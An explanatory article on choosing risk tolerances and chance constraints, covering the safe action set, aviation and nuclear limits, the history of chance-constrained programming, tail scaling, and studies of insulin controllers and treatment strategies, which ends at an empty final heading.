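# Choosing a Risk Tolerance: How Limits on Rare, Severe Harm Decide Which Actions Count as Safe

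## What is a risk tolerance, and what does it decide?

A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a named harmful event, over a named period, that a decision-maker accepts. Engineers, regulators and designers of automatic controllers use such limits when an activity is useful but nobody can make it perfectly safe. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public counts as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) quote these figures and ask whether companies that build the most capable AI systems should adopt similar limits.

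A risk tolerance is also commonly called a "risk threshold", "risk limit" or "tolerability limit". NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk" to achieve its objectives, and prescribes no amount. NIST's glossary for its publications has several other definitions, including one that refers to an acceptable "degree of uncertainty". Readiness is a state of mind, but a controller needs a number to choose an action, usually written ε (epsilon).

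### From a number to a set of actions

Take a decision-maker with several possible actions. Each action has a benefit. Each may also bring about a hazard, meaning an event that causes harm if it occurs, and the hazard has a probability and a severity, which is the size of the loss if it does occur. The safe action set, or feasible set, contains every action a whose hazard probability p(a) is within the tolerance:

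S(ε) = { a : p(a) ≤ ε }

The decision-maker then discards every action outside the set and takes the most beneficial of those that remain. An action slightly over the limit is discarded however much good it would do. The remaining actions are compared only on their benefits, even if one is just under the limit and another carries no risk.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, built a controller of this kind and tested it on simulated diabetes patients. Every three minutes, the controller estimates the risk that each candidate dose of insulin will soon leave the patient's blood sugar dangerously low. It rules out doses whose estimated risk exceeds a limit the user chooses, then gives the remaining dose with the highest estimated value. The value estimate already includes some caution, because it gives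 more weight to the more pessimistic of several estimates as the risk rises. If every dose exceeds the limit, the controller gives the one with the lowest estimated risk.

That last provision is a fallback action, which the two-step rule needs because there may be no action that meets the tolerance. In one evaluation, the predicted risk exceeded the limit in 47.6% of steps, which suggests that the controller used its fallback almost half the time. The controller works with estimated risks, so its safe set can differ from the one that the true probabilities would give, and Liu and colleagues distinguish the two.

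### Five actions

In a small example of the rule, benefits and losses are in the same unit. The expected loss is the hazard probability times the loss, and the net value is the benefit minus the expected loss. Action A is doing nothing.

| Action | Benefit | Hazard probability | Loss if the hazard occurs | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | one in a million | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
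| C | 5 | one in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| D | 6 | one in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | −94 |
| E | 9 | one in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | −1 |

Without a limit, someone who looks only at benefit picks E and loses 1 per use on average. A tolerance of one in 1,000 rules out E but allows A to D. The same person then picks D, the most beneficial of these, and loses 94 per use on average, so adding the safety limit makes the outcome far worse.

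The problem is that the limit treated "some harm occurs" as a single hazard, so a loss of 1,000 and a loss of 1,000,000 counted the same. If the larger loss has its own tolerance, say one in 100,000, D is ruled out as well. That leaves A, B and C, and the decision-maker takes C, which has the highest net value in the table. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues observe that regulatory limits on fatalities more often consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity than of a single pair.

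### What a complete tolerance names

So a limit of "one in 1,000" can't be applied until someone says which event it concerns. The event's scope matters as much as its severity. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It then assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides the limit by 100, which leaves one per billion flight-hours for each condition. Both limits express the same objective, but anyone who compared the numbers without the events would think the second was 100 times stricter.

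AI companies have often left the event vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company had ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase, and had promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. Under the assessment's criteria, companies should set a maximum amount of risk in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity. Instead of risk tolerances, such companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model that trigger extra safeguards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) object that these thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors that affect the size of the risk, such as who might attempt an attack.

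A tolerance also needs a horizon, the period or number of steps over which the risk counts. The insulin controller makes 480 decisions a day, so a tolerance of one in 1,000 per decision is up to 480 times looser than one in 1,000 per day. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training control software for robots, uses a whole run as the horizon. The probability that the robot stays within its safe region at every step of the run must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerance.

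A risk tolerance also needs a unit of activity. Accident statistics are given per flight, per departure or per flight-hour, and the airworthiness federation prefers hours because time of exposure "relates best to our lives". A ten-hour flight carries ten times the risk of a one-hour flight if the risk is fixed per hour, but the same risk if it is fixed per flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), uses the "average probability per flight hour". An average can hide a few dangerous minutes in a long, otherwise quiet flight.

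### Other numbers that look like a tolerance

Several quantities resemble a tolerance closely enough that people exchange them by mistake. The most common confusion is with the confidence level, which expresses how sure one is that a risk estimate or a guarantee holds. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an AI agent may carry out an action directly, uses both numbers in one statement: with probability at least 1 − δ, the harm risk of the actions it lets through is at most ε. (Here δ concerns confidence, whereas in the robot work the plain δ is the tolerance. Symbols are no guide.) The link between the two is a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent test records show an average harm R̂, then for a cut-off fixed in advance the true risk R satisfies

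R ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Put in 1,000 records with no harm in any of them. At 95% confidence the bound is 3.9%; at 99% it is 4.8%. A decision-maker with a tolerance of 4% can approve the system at the lower confidence and cannot at the higher one, although the system, the data and the tolerance are the same in both cases. Sharper bounds exist, but they too need a confidence level from somewhere.

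A loss limit is the largest amount allowed for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. A rule might require that losses in the worst 1% of cases average no more than 50,000. The 50,000 is the loss limit and the 1% is the tail share. The tail share only determines which outcomes go into the average, though readers tend to mistake it for a tolerance. Harm may occur in more than 1% of cases, or never.

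Cost limits come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the constrained version, the designer also assigns costs to what the system does and caps the expected total cost over an episode. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, define the safe policies as exactly those that respect all such caps. A cost need not involve a hazard. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station.

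Matters get confusing when the cost does stand for danger. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven kinds of safety constraint, and one symbol, the "safety threshold", is an expected sum of costs in some of them and a probability in another. If every step in an unsafe state costs 1, the two are related by an inequality:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

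Capping the expected number of unsafe steps per run at 0.01 keeps the probability of a violation at or below 0.01, but a probability that low does not guarantee an equally low expected number. For example, one robot could enter the unsafe region in one run out of 1,000 and stay there for 100 steps, while another touches its edge for a single step in one run out of ten. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per run, so a cost constraint, which caps that average, allows both or neither, even though the second robot is a hundred times as likely to have a violation. Mestres and colleagues conclude more generally that a suitable cost constraint can imply a limit on the probability of violation, but that the two are not equivalent.

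The cut-off on a risk score can also be mistaken for the rate of harm it allows. In *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate mobile phones, a monitoring model gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1, and the agent proceeds only if the score is below a cut-off. *CORA* calibrates this cut-off to control how often the agent carries out a harmful action. A cut-off of 0.3 could correspond to a harm rate of 1% or 20%, depending on how the monitor scores actions. Similarly, the insulin controller's limit of 0.25 can't be read as permission for a one-in-four chance of low blood sugar, because its score estimates the "likelihood or severity" of trouble.

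### Why rare, severe harm is the hard case

Most of these distinctions matter little for frequent, minor harms, because the average is informative, people can quickly estimate it from experience, and they soon notice a poor choice of limit. As harms become rarer and more severe, the average becomes less informative and harder to estimate from experience, and a poor limit takes longer to notice.

An average can hide a rare catastrophe. Action B has an expected loss of 1, the same as an action that loses exactly 1 every time. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps, where most runs cause almost no harm and a few cause a great deal. If the bad runs have probability ε and loss C, the expected loss is roughly ε × C, which can be small even when C is enormous. Averages can also rank actions in the wrong order for someone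 who fears the worst case, since E has ten times the expected loss of B but a worst loss a thousand times smaller.

Experience is not much help either. Someone who uses action D 1,000 times has a 90% chance of collecting 6,000 in benefit and seeing no harm. The record for C would look just as clean, because C has the same hazard probability, so the user couldn't tell from either record that one action risks a thousand times more than the other. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) treats this scarcity of extreme observations as a central difficulty in training a system to avoid them, and uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest losses on record.

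A single occurrence can also wipe out everything gained before it. D needs about 167,000 uses to earn back a loss of 1,000,000, but the hazard strikes on average once in 10,000 uses. B needs 500,000 uses to earn back the same loss and suffers it on average once in a million, so it produces a net gain over a long enough series. But if the loss would bankrupt the firm and the disaster comes early, the firm never collects the later gains that make B's net value in the table positive.

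### Penalty, average or tail

A designer has three basic ways to make a system take harm into account. One is to subtract a penalty for harm from the benefit. *Safe Start* (2026) studies a version in which the decision-maker minimises the expected loss plus a weighted extreme-risk term, such as the probability of a rare event. No action is then forbidden outright, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any amount of risk. In the five-action example, subtracting each action's expected loss from its benefit reproduces the net-value column, and C ranks first. The weight is difficult to set. Belouadah and colleagues report that penalty methods in reinforcement learning need careful tuning, and that without it they produce either overcautious policies or persistent violations.

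A limit on the average forbids actions whose expected loss is too high. A limit of 2 rules out D and E, and C is again the best of the remaining actions. B is also allowed, even though it could cause a loss of a million.

The remaining option is to limit the tail, the small share of outcomes that contains the serious harm. A chance constraint caps the hazard's probability, while a limit on CVaR caps the average of the worst losses. Pan and colleagues choose a measure related to CVaR that gives more weight to worse outcomes, partly because an average limit strict enough to catch rare disasters may also over-penalise ordinary, harmless runs. The decision-maker must also choose which part of the tail to cap. If they cap the probability of any hazard at one in 100,000, only A and B qualify, and the rule selects B. It rejects C, even though C offers more than twice the benefit and its loss could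 never exceed 1,000.

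## How does a limit on the probability of harm select actions?

The five-action example came with its hazard probabilities filled in. In practice someone has to derive them from a model of what could go wrong. Write x for the action, ξ (xi) for everything the decision-maker doesn't know when choosing it, and g(x, ξ) for a function that is positive exactly when the hazard occurs. The decision-maker then has to

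minimise f(x) subject to P( g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε

where f(x) is the cost of the action. The second half of the line is a chance constraint, and the safe action set contains every x that satisfies it.

Suppose a fuel merchant must choose a stock x before winter. Demand ξ follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the hazard is running out, so g(x, ξ) = ξ − x. A tolerance of 1% requires a stock of at least 100 + 2.33 × 10, or about 123. Storage costs money, so the merchant buys only 123. When safety costs money, the cheapest allowed action is typically also the riskiest allowed one, with a probability of harm equal to the tolerance.

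### A policy that holds almost always

The first chance constraint was also about fuel. In the 1950s Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were helping Standard Oil of New Jersey schedule its heating oil, demand for which depended on the weather. Their 1958 paper, *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, lists other complications, including limited storage, minimum supplies and the division of production between refineries. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the team first modelled the problem as a game in which nature picks the worst possible weather. They dropped this model because "clairvoyant malevolence" seemed a poor description of weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but demand in some possible winters would have exceeded what it could supply, and it had already fallen short several times.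 The team therefore wanted a policy that would almost always hold, and Charnes and Cooper published the general method in 1959 as *Chance-Constrained Programming*.

The formula leaves out what happens in the remaining winters. A rival method, stochastic programming with recourse, includes the cost of correcting a shortfall. In 1981, *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compared the two and judged chance constraints seriously deficient for modelling practical decisions. The objection is strong for heating oil, because emergency supplies have a price and a large shortfall costs more than a small one. It is weaker where no remedy exists or where the cost of a remedy is unknown.

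Charnes and colleagues also point out that the probability in the constraint can be total or conditional. Suppose the merchant sees a forecast before buying, and it predicts a severe winter one year in ten. Under a total limit of 1%, the merchant could accept a 10% chance of running out after a severe forecast and no chance in other years, because the average is still 1%. A conditional limit of 1% applies after every forecast, so it rules this out. The total limit is cheaper for the merchant, but customers who have heard a severe forecast may object to a 10% chance of running out.

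### Single and joint constraints

Most actions can go wrong in more than one way. Suppose an action has two independent hazards, each with a probability of 0.8%. If each hazard has its own 1% limit, the action passes both. These are single constraints (Charnes and colleagues call them "individual"). A joint constraint limits the probability that anything at all goes wrong, which here is

1 − (1 − 0.008)² = 1.59%

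so the action fails a joint limit of 1%. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, a 1965 paper by Miller and Wagner, examined the mathematics of the joint form.

The gap widens with more hazards. A company with 50 depots, each with a 1% chance of running out, would have a shortage somewhere in about 40% of winters if the depots were independent. They probably aren't, because the same cold spell raises demand at all of them. If the depots always ran out together, the chance of a shortage somewhere would be 1%. In general, this joint probability lies between the largest of the separate probabilities and their sum, depending on how the hazards are related. A joint constraint therefore requires a model of how the hazards occur together, while single constraints require only a model of each hazard.

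A simple way to avoid modelling the relation between hazards is to divide the joint tolerance among them. Two hazards limited to 0.5% each can't exceed 1% together, however they are related. The airworthiness federation divides its accident objective among 100 failure conditions in the same way. But dividing the tolerance rules out some acceptable actions. If the two 0.8% hazards always occurred together, the action would meet the joint limit of 1% but fail both of the 0.5% limits.

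The right form depends on who bears the harm. Customers of one depot care about that depot, so they may want a separate limit for each depot. On an aircraft, any one of the failures could kill everybody on board, so the limit should apply to the joint probability.

### Why the allowed actions are hard to find

Checking a joint constraint for 50 depots requires integrating over 50 uncertain demands at once. A grid with ten values for each demand would have 10⁵⁰ points. *On Chance Constrained Programming Problems with Joint Constraints* reported in 1973 that no efficient numerical method existed for computing such probabilities, even when the demands were jointly normal. Simulation avoids the grid but takes much more computation when ε is small. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) notes that exact formulas exist only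 for special combinations of constraint and distribution, and that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

The other obstacle is that the safe set may not be convex. A set is convex if every blend of two allowed actions is also allowed. Optimisers depend on this because, with a convex set and a convex objective, an algorithm can improve its answer step by step, and when no small step helps, it has found the best action. A chance constraint can destroy convexity even in a simple problem. For example, two depots, north and south, each need 10 units in an ordinary winter. In 0.8% of winters a northern freeze raises the north's need to 20, and in another 0.8% a southern freeze does the same to the south. The joint tolerance is 1%.

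| Stock in the north | Stock in the south | Winters with a shortage | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.8% (southern freeze) | yes |
| 10 | 20 | 0.8% (northern freeze) | yes |
| 15 | 15 | 1.6% (either freeze) | no |

The third plan is the midpoint of the first two and uses the same total stock, but it fails. To move between the two good plans in small steps without leaving the safe set, an optimiser would first have to increase the stock, which raises the cost. If it accepts only steps that lower the cost, it stays at the plan it started from, even if the other is cheaper. The constraint is also unattractive because it allows the company to leave one region unprotected against its freeze but forbids it to half-protect both.

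In 1971 Prékopa, in *Logarithmic concave measures with application to stochastic programming*, found a large class of problems that escape this trouble. Let h(x) be the probability that plan x avoids a shortage. Prékopa proved that if demand has a distribution of a certain kind, which includes the normal, then for any two plans x and y and any weight λ between 0 and 1

h( λx + (1 − λ)y ) ≥ h(x)^λ × h(y)^(1 − λ)

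If x and y both avoid a shortage with probability at least 1 − ε, the right-hand side is at least 1 − ε too. So the blend is allowed, and the set is convex. The demands in the table fall outside Prékopa's class because there are gaps between their possible values.

The theorem also requires a condition on the constraint function, which *Convexity of chance constraints for elliptical and skewed distributions with copula structures* (2025) points out doesn't always hold. The condition can fail when an uncertain quantity multiplies the decision, as an uncertain return multiplies the sum invested. Even when the safe set is convex, the probability may be hard to compute. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) cite a simple constraint with uniformly distributed coefficients whose safe set is convex for every ε below one half, although computing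 the probability accurately is intractable unless P = NP. They write that a convex set and a computable probability rarely occur together.

### Ways round the difficulty

For some distributions, an exact formula can replace the probability. Such a formula converted the merchant's 1% limit into a stock of 123. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) gives conditions under which this replacement removes every random element from the problem.

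In other cases, one can replace the constraint with a stricter condition that is convex and easy to compute. Every action that passes the stricter test also meets the original limit, but the test rejects some actions that would have met it too. Suppose a merchant has 100 independent customers, each of whom may need up to one unit more or less than expected. If the merchant holds Ω × √100 units above expected demand, one of the bounds that Nemirovski and Shapiro describe keeps the probability of a shortage at or below exp(−Ω²/2). For a 1% tolerance, Ω is 3.03, so a reserve of about 30 units is enough, whereas covering every case would take 100. The bound requires independence and limits on each customer's demand, but nothing more about the distributions. If the merchant knew that each customer was equally likely to need one unit more or one unit less, a reserve of 24 would be enough, so without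 that knowledge the merchant holds six extra units.

A limit on CVaR is another such stricter condition, and reinforcement learning has one that is stricter still. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) caps the probability that a policy's total cost over a run exceeds a limit. The method uses only the mean and variance of the cost, through Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. At a tolerance of 1%, the inequality requires the mean cost to be almost ten standard deviations below the limit, while 2.33 would be enough for a normal distribution. Every policy that passes this test also passes the CVaR test, and every policy that passes the CVaR test meets the probability limit. The benefit of the stricter test is that the learner gets a signal from every run, including the many runs without a violation. In the paper's experiments,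 it was the only method that reliably kept to the limit during training in all three environments.

The remaining option is the scenario approach, which samples many possible values of ξ and accepts only actions that are safe in all of them. This preserves convexity but needs more samples as ε falls. Sharma and Sivaranjani (2023), in *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*, use it to steer a simulated quadcopter past an obstacle whose position is uncertain. They prefer it because a distribution chosen for convenience may be wrong and convex approximations may be too cautious.

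### A controller that learns to predict the risk

Liu and colleagues' insulin controller avoids the integral by using a predictor trained to estimate the risk directly. It also avoids the problem of shape because it chooses from a short list of doses and can check each one.

The controller can't observe the patient's meals or how much of an earlier dose has yet to act. It summarises the last 24 minutes in a few numbers: the current glucose reading, its trend, the previous dose and an estimate of the insulin still active. The predictor uses these numbers to give each candidate dose a risk score between 0 and 1. The limit is conditional in the sense of Charnes and colleagues because it applies separately to each decision, given the recent history.

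Five separately trained estimators then judge how good each dose would be in the long run. If ρ is the risk score, the controller computes

value = (1 − ρ) × highest estimate + ρ × lowest estimate

With invented numbers, a decision might look like this:

| Dose | Risk score | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 5 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Small | 0.20 | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
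| Large | 0.40 | 12 | 4 | 8.8 |

The user's limit is 0.25, so the controller rules out the large dose and gives the small one. The blended value alone would have chosen the large dose, so the cut-off is still needed even though the value has some caution built in. During training, the learner also loses reward in proportion to the risk score of each dose it gives.

Liu and colleagues trained the controller for a month of simulated time on each virtual patient and then evaluated it over 14 days on 10 patients. The usual measure is time in range, the share of time with blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Blood sugar below 70 is the acute danger, which the risk score is meant to anticipate. The comparison included PID, a classical feedback controller; a rule that doses at meals; PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method without a safety component; safety-focused versions of PPO and of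 DQN, another reinforcement-learning method; and a planner that tracks the probabilities of the patient's hidden states.

| Controller | Adults: in range | Adults: below 70 | Adolescents: in range | Adolescents: below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |
| PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 66.6% | 20.3% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 13.8% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 66.3% | 13.3% |
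| Safe-DQN | 75.7% | 1.9% | 65.6% | 15.1% |
| Planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 10.0% |
| Meal rule | 58.4% | 26.3% | 54.8% | 21.3% |

The risk-gated controller had the best time in range in both groups and took about 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 62 for the planner. However, simulated adults using it spent about an hour a day with blood sugar below 70, nearly twice as long as under PPO, which has no risk limit. PPO and its safer version reduced time with low blood sugar by leaving it too high for longer, over 20% of the time compared with 13.8% for the risk-gated controller. In adults, the new controller therefore strikes a better overall balance but does worse on low blood sugar, the hazard its limit covers. Results also varied widely between patients. The standard deviation of adult time in range was 12 points, while the controller's lead over PID was 1.6 points.

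We cannot attribute the whole result to the limit, because the glucose version also has hard-coded rules that withhold insulin when blood sugar is clearly low or falling, and a rule-based teacher guided the early training.

In Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, the controller cut the average safety cost from PPO's 109.87 to 36.93 on one task and from 278.48 to 106.47 on another, but earned less than half of PPO's reward on each. Liu and colleagues emphasise that it had the highest ratio of reward to cost of all methods on both tasks, but a high ratio doesn't show that a policy is within any particular limit. Two of the ten other methods had lower costs on the first task, and five did on the second, though all of them earned less reward than the controller. The two on the first task ended with slightly negative reward.

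### Can 0.25 be read as a probability of harm?

Liu and colleagues varied the limit while holding the other settings fixed, with three random seeds for each value. Smaller limits made the controller more conservative, while larger ones allowed riskier doses and could substantially increase the time blood sugar spent below 70. They kept 0.25 because it gave a good balance between time in range and low blood sugar in the simulator, and they list having to calibrate the limit by hand as one of the method's limitations.

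The score might still be a probability, whatever the reason for choosing the cut-off. The theory defines risk as the probability of low blood sugar at the next step, but the working score may also reflect severity, and its training labels can come from a hazard formula instead of recorded violations. To test the predictor, Liu and colleagues applied the controller's risk formula to the glucose reading that followed and compared the result with the forecast. The two had a correlation of 0.998 and fell on the same side of 0.25 in 98.1% of steps. The predictor therefore anticipates the formula's output very well, but the test can't show whether harm occurs in a quarter of cases with a score of 0.25, because the same formula produced both sides of the comparison.

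The forecast exceeded the limit in 47.6% of steps and the later calculation in 49.3%. Together with the 98.1% agreement, these figures imply that in nearly all the mismatches the forecast was under the limit and the later value was over it. Such mismatches would happen eight or nine times a day.

A rough check suggests that the score is higher than the true frequency of low readings. If it were an accurate probability of a reading below 70 at the next step, at least a quarter of the 47.6% of steps above the limit, or 11.9% of all steps, would lead to one. The average share of low readings was 4.2% for adults and 11.2% for adolescents. The check isn't conclusive, because the patients behind the 47.6% may have had more low readings than average, and the score may cover more than the next step. A direct test would be to group the decisions by score and count how often low blood sugar followed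 in each group. The user could then set the cut-off at the score where that frequency reaches the tolerance. That cut-off might be well above or below 0.25.

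## What happens to the safe set as the tolerance tightens?

When Liu and colleagues lowered the limit on their insulin controller, it became more cautious. Much of that follows from logic alone. An action whose hazard probability is at most one in 1,000 also has a hazard probability of at most one in 100, so every action that passes a stricter test passes a looser one too:

if ε′ ≤ ε, then S(ε′) ⊆ S(ε)

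Lowering the tolerance can remove actions from the safe set but never add any, so the safe sets are nested. The best attainable benefit can therefore only fall or stay the same, because every action in the smaller set was already available in the larger one.

The five actions from the earlier example behave like this:

| Tolerance | Safe action set | Choice | Benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
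| one in 100 | A, B, C, D, E | E | 9 | −1 |
| one in 1,000 | A, B, C, D | D | 6 | −94 |
| one in 100,000 | A, B | B | 2 | 1 |
| one in ten million | A | A | 0 | 0 |

The benefit falls at every step, but the net value falls, rises, then falls again. Net value can move in either direction even though the safe sets are nested, because the rule selects actions by their benefit without accounting for the size of the loss.

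The rule doesn't choose C, the action with the highest net value, at any tolerance. D has the same hazard probability as C, so it is allowed whenever C is, and its larger benefit ranks it higher. Only the separate limit for larger losses can exclude D while still allowing C.

The safe set also changes only at particular values. E drops out as soon as the tolerance goes below one in 100, and the set then stays the same until the tolerance goes below one in 10,000, when C and D drop out together. The system would therefore do the same thing with a tolerance of one in 500 as with one in 5,000.

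This assumes that only the number changes. If a designer also switches from a tolerance per day to one per decision, a smaller number can set a looser limit, and the safe set may grow.

### How much each step costs

With a continuous range of actions, the set shrinks smoothly, and we can work out how fast. Suppose an operator puts a load x, between 0 and 10, on a cable that breaks if the total force on it reaches 10. Wind adds a random force W. More load is more useful, so the operator wants the largest x that satisfies

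P(x + W ≥ 10) = P(W ≥ 10 − x) ≤ ε

Let q(ε) be the force that the wind reaches with probability ε. The condition holds when the unused capacity, 10 − x, is at least q(ε). The safe set therefore runs from 0 to

x = 10 − q(ε)

and q(ε) is the safety margin. Its size depends on the distribution of W. The table compares a standard normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one in which P(W > w) = 1/w² for every w above 1, so that q(ε) = 1/√ε.

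| Tolerance | Margin, normal | Largest safe load, normal | Margin, heavy tail | Largest safe load, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 8.72 | 3.16 | 6.84 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 7.67 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 6.91 | 31.6 | none |
| one in a million | 4.75 | 5.25 | 1,000 | none |
| one in a billion | 6.00 | 4.00 | 31,600 | none |

If wind is normally distributed, the operator can make the tolerance a hundred million times stricter and still carry almost half the original load. Each tenfold tightening lowers the maximum load by less than the one before. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers it by 1.04 units, while each tenfold step between one in a million and one in a billion lowers it by about 0.4.

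With the heavy tail, each factor of ten multiplies the margin by about 3.2. At 0.01 the operator can carry nothing. Below that the safe set is empty, because the wind alone reaches 10 one time in 100 and even an unloaded cable is too risky. (The heavy-tailed wind is also stronger on average, 2 units compared with 0. That explains some of the difference at 0.1 but not the collapse.)

A more general result comes from Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*. One of their questions is how much capacity an electricity distributor must add to halve its chance of a serious shortage from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Under fairly broad conditions, they prove that the lowest cost v(ε) of meeting a chance constraint behaves like

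v(ε) ≈ v\* × s(ε)^r

as ε approaches zero. Here s(ε) is the level that the uncertain quantity with the heaviest tail exceeds with probability ε, v\* is a constant, and r depends on how the decision enters the constraint. When capacity has to cover demand, r is 1, so the cost grows in proportion to s(ε). For an investor r can be −1, because the way to become safer is to shrink the risky holdings towards zero.

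The distributor's answer then depends on the tail of demand. Starting from a risk of one in 1,000, halving the risk takes about 10% more capacity if the probability of high demand falls off exponentially, and about 26% more if it falls in inverse proportion to the cube of demand. A distributor that doubles its budget can cut the risk to one in a million with the exponential tail, but only to one in 8,000 with the cubic one.

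The growth rate doesn't depend on how the uncertain quantities move together, which affects only the constant. A planner who misjudges the relation between depots will therefore misjudge the cost by a bounded factor, however small ε becomes, though the resulting plan may still miss its tolerance. Deo and Murthy checked the formula on a simulated network of five factories and 50 distribution centres, with both light-tailed and heavy-tailed demand. The formula predicted the growth of the cost well, but was less accurate about its level when one joint constraint covered all 50 centres than when each centre had its own.

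The theorem assumes that the decision-maker can always scale a plan up (or down, for the investor). In such problems, tightening the tolerance makes safe plans more expensive but never empties the safe set. But the cable's strength is fixed, so a growing margin eventually uses up the whole range and leaves the safe set empty.

### A tolerance sweep on simulated patients

In both examples the distribution was known. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) studies choices where the distribution must be estimated from past records. For instance, a hospital has several standing strategies for treating a disease and a budget of treatments per patient. The hazard is that a patient receives more treatments than the budget allows, and the benefit is survival.

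For each strategy, the method needs an estimate of the survival rate and a sample of possible treatment totals. It uses the share of totals above the budget as the strategy's hazard probability, then applies the usual two-step rule.

A limit on the average total would miss differences in how often strategies exceed the budget. Kim and Jang give the example of two strategies with two treatment steps each. One tosses a single coin to decide whether to treat at both steps or at neither. The other tosses a new coin at each step. Both treat half the time at each step, so both average one treatment per patient. But with a budget of one treatment, the first strategy exceeds it half the time and the second only a quarter of the time.

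The main test uses a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 21 treatment strategies ranging from mild to aggressive. The simulator makes it possible to run every strategy on thousands of simulated patients and learn its true results. With a budget of 12 treatments, 12 of the 21 strategies stay within it on average. Five of those exceed it in more than a fifth of cases, so a tolerance of 0.2 rules them out.

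Kim and Jang then added random errors of 15% to the estimates, to imitate an imperfect predictor, and varied the tolerance. They measured regret, defined as the survival lost compared with the best strategy that stays within the budget on average. The last column is that strategy's survival rate, 79.9%, minus the regret.

| Tolerance for an overrun | Regret (percentage points) | Survival |
|---|---|---|
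| 0.02 | 46.4 | 33.5% |
| 0.05 | 42.0 | 37.9% |
| 0.10 | 36.4 | 43.5% |
| 0.20 | 26.6 | 53.3% |
| 0.30 | 16.9 | 63.0% |
| 0.40 | 8.9 | 71.0% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 77.4% |

Above 0.5, the regret becomes negative because the rule starts to choose strategies that exceed the budget even on average, which the benchmark is not allowed to do. At 0.7, 97.3% of the rule's choices exceed the budget on average.

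The strictest tolerance in the table allows the smallest chance of an overrun, but 46 fewer patients in every 100 survive than under the benchmark. The tolerance limits overruns, while deaths count only as lost benefit, and the rule requires meeting the limit however much benefit is lost. Whether that is sensible depends on what an overrun does. A strict limit may be right if the budget stands for a toxic cumulative dose, but it is absurd if going over means ordering more antibiotics. The choice of ε implies how much survival to give up per unit of overrun probability, but nobody has to state that trade-off when choosing it.

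When there are only a few strategies to choose from, the risk actually taken can also be well below the limit. At a tolerance of 0.2, or 20%, the chosen strategy went over the budget in 12.6% of cases. The best plan in the fuel merchant's problem used the whole tolerance because the merchant could adjust the stock in tiny steps. With a short list, there may be no strategy whose risk is just below the limit.

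In another test problem, scheduling engine overhauls, almost all of the tolerance's effect comes at a single threshold. With a budget of three crew-hours, one strategy raises the share of engines that finish without an unplanned failure by 56 percentage points, but the rule accepts it only once the tolerance passes about 0.43. At larger budgets the tolerance hardly matters. In all four simulated problems, regret never rose as the tolerance loosened, but the curves were too irregular for Kim and Jang to find a stable bend, where a little more risk stops bringing much more benefit. Such a bend would have given designers a convenient place to set the tolerance.

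### When nothing passes

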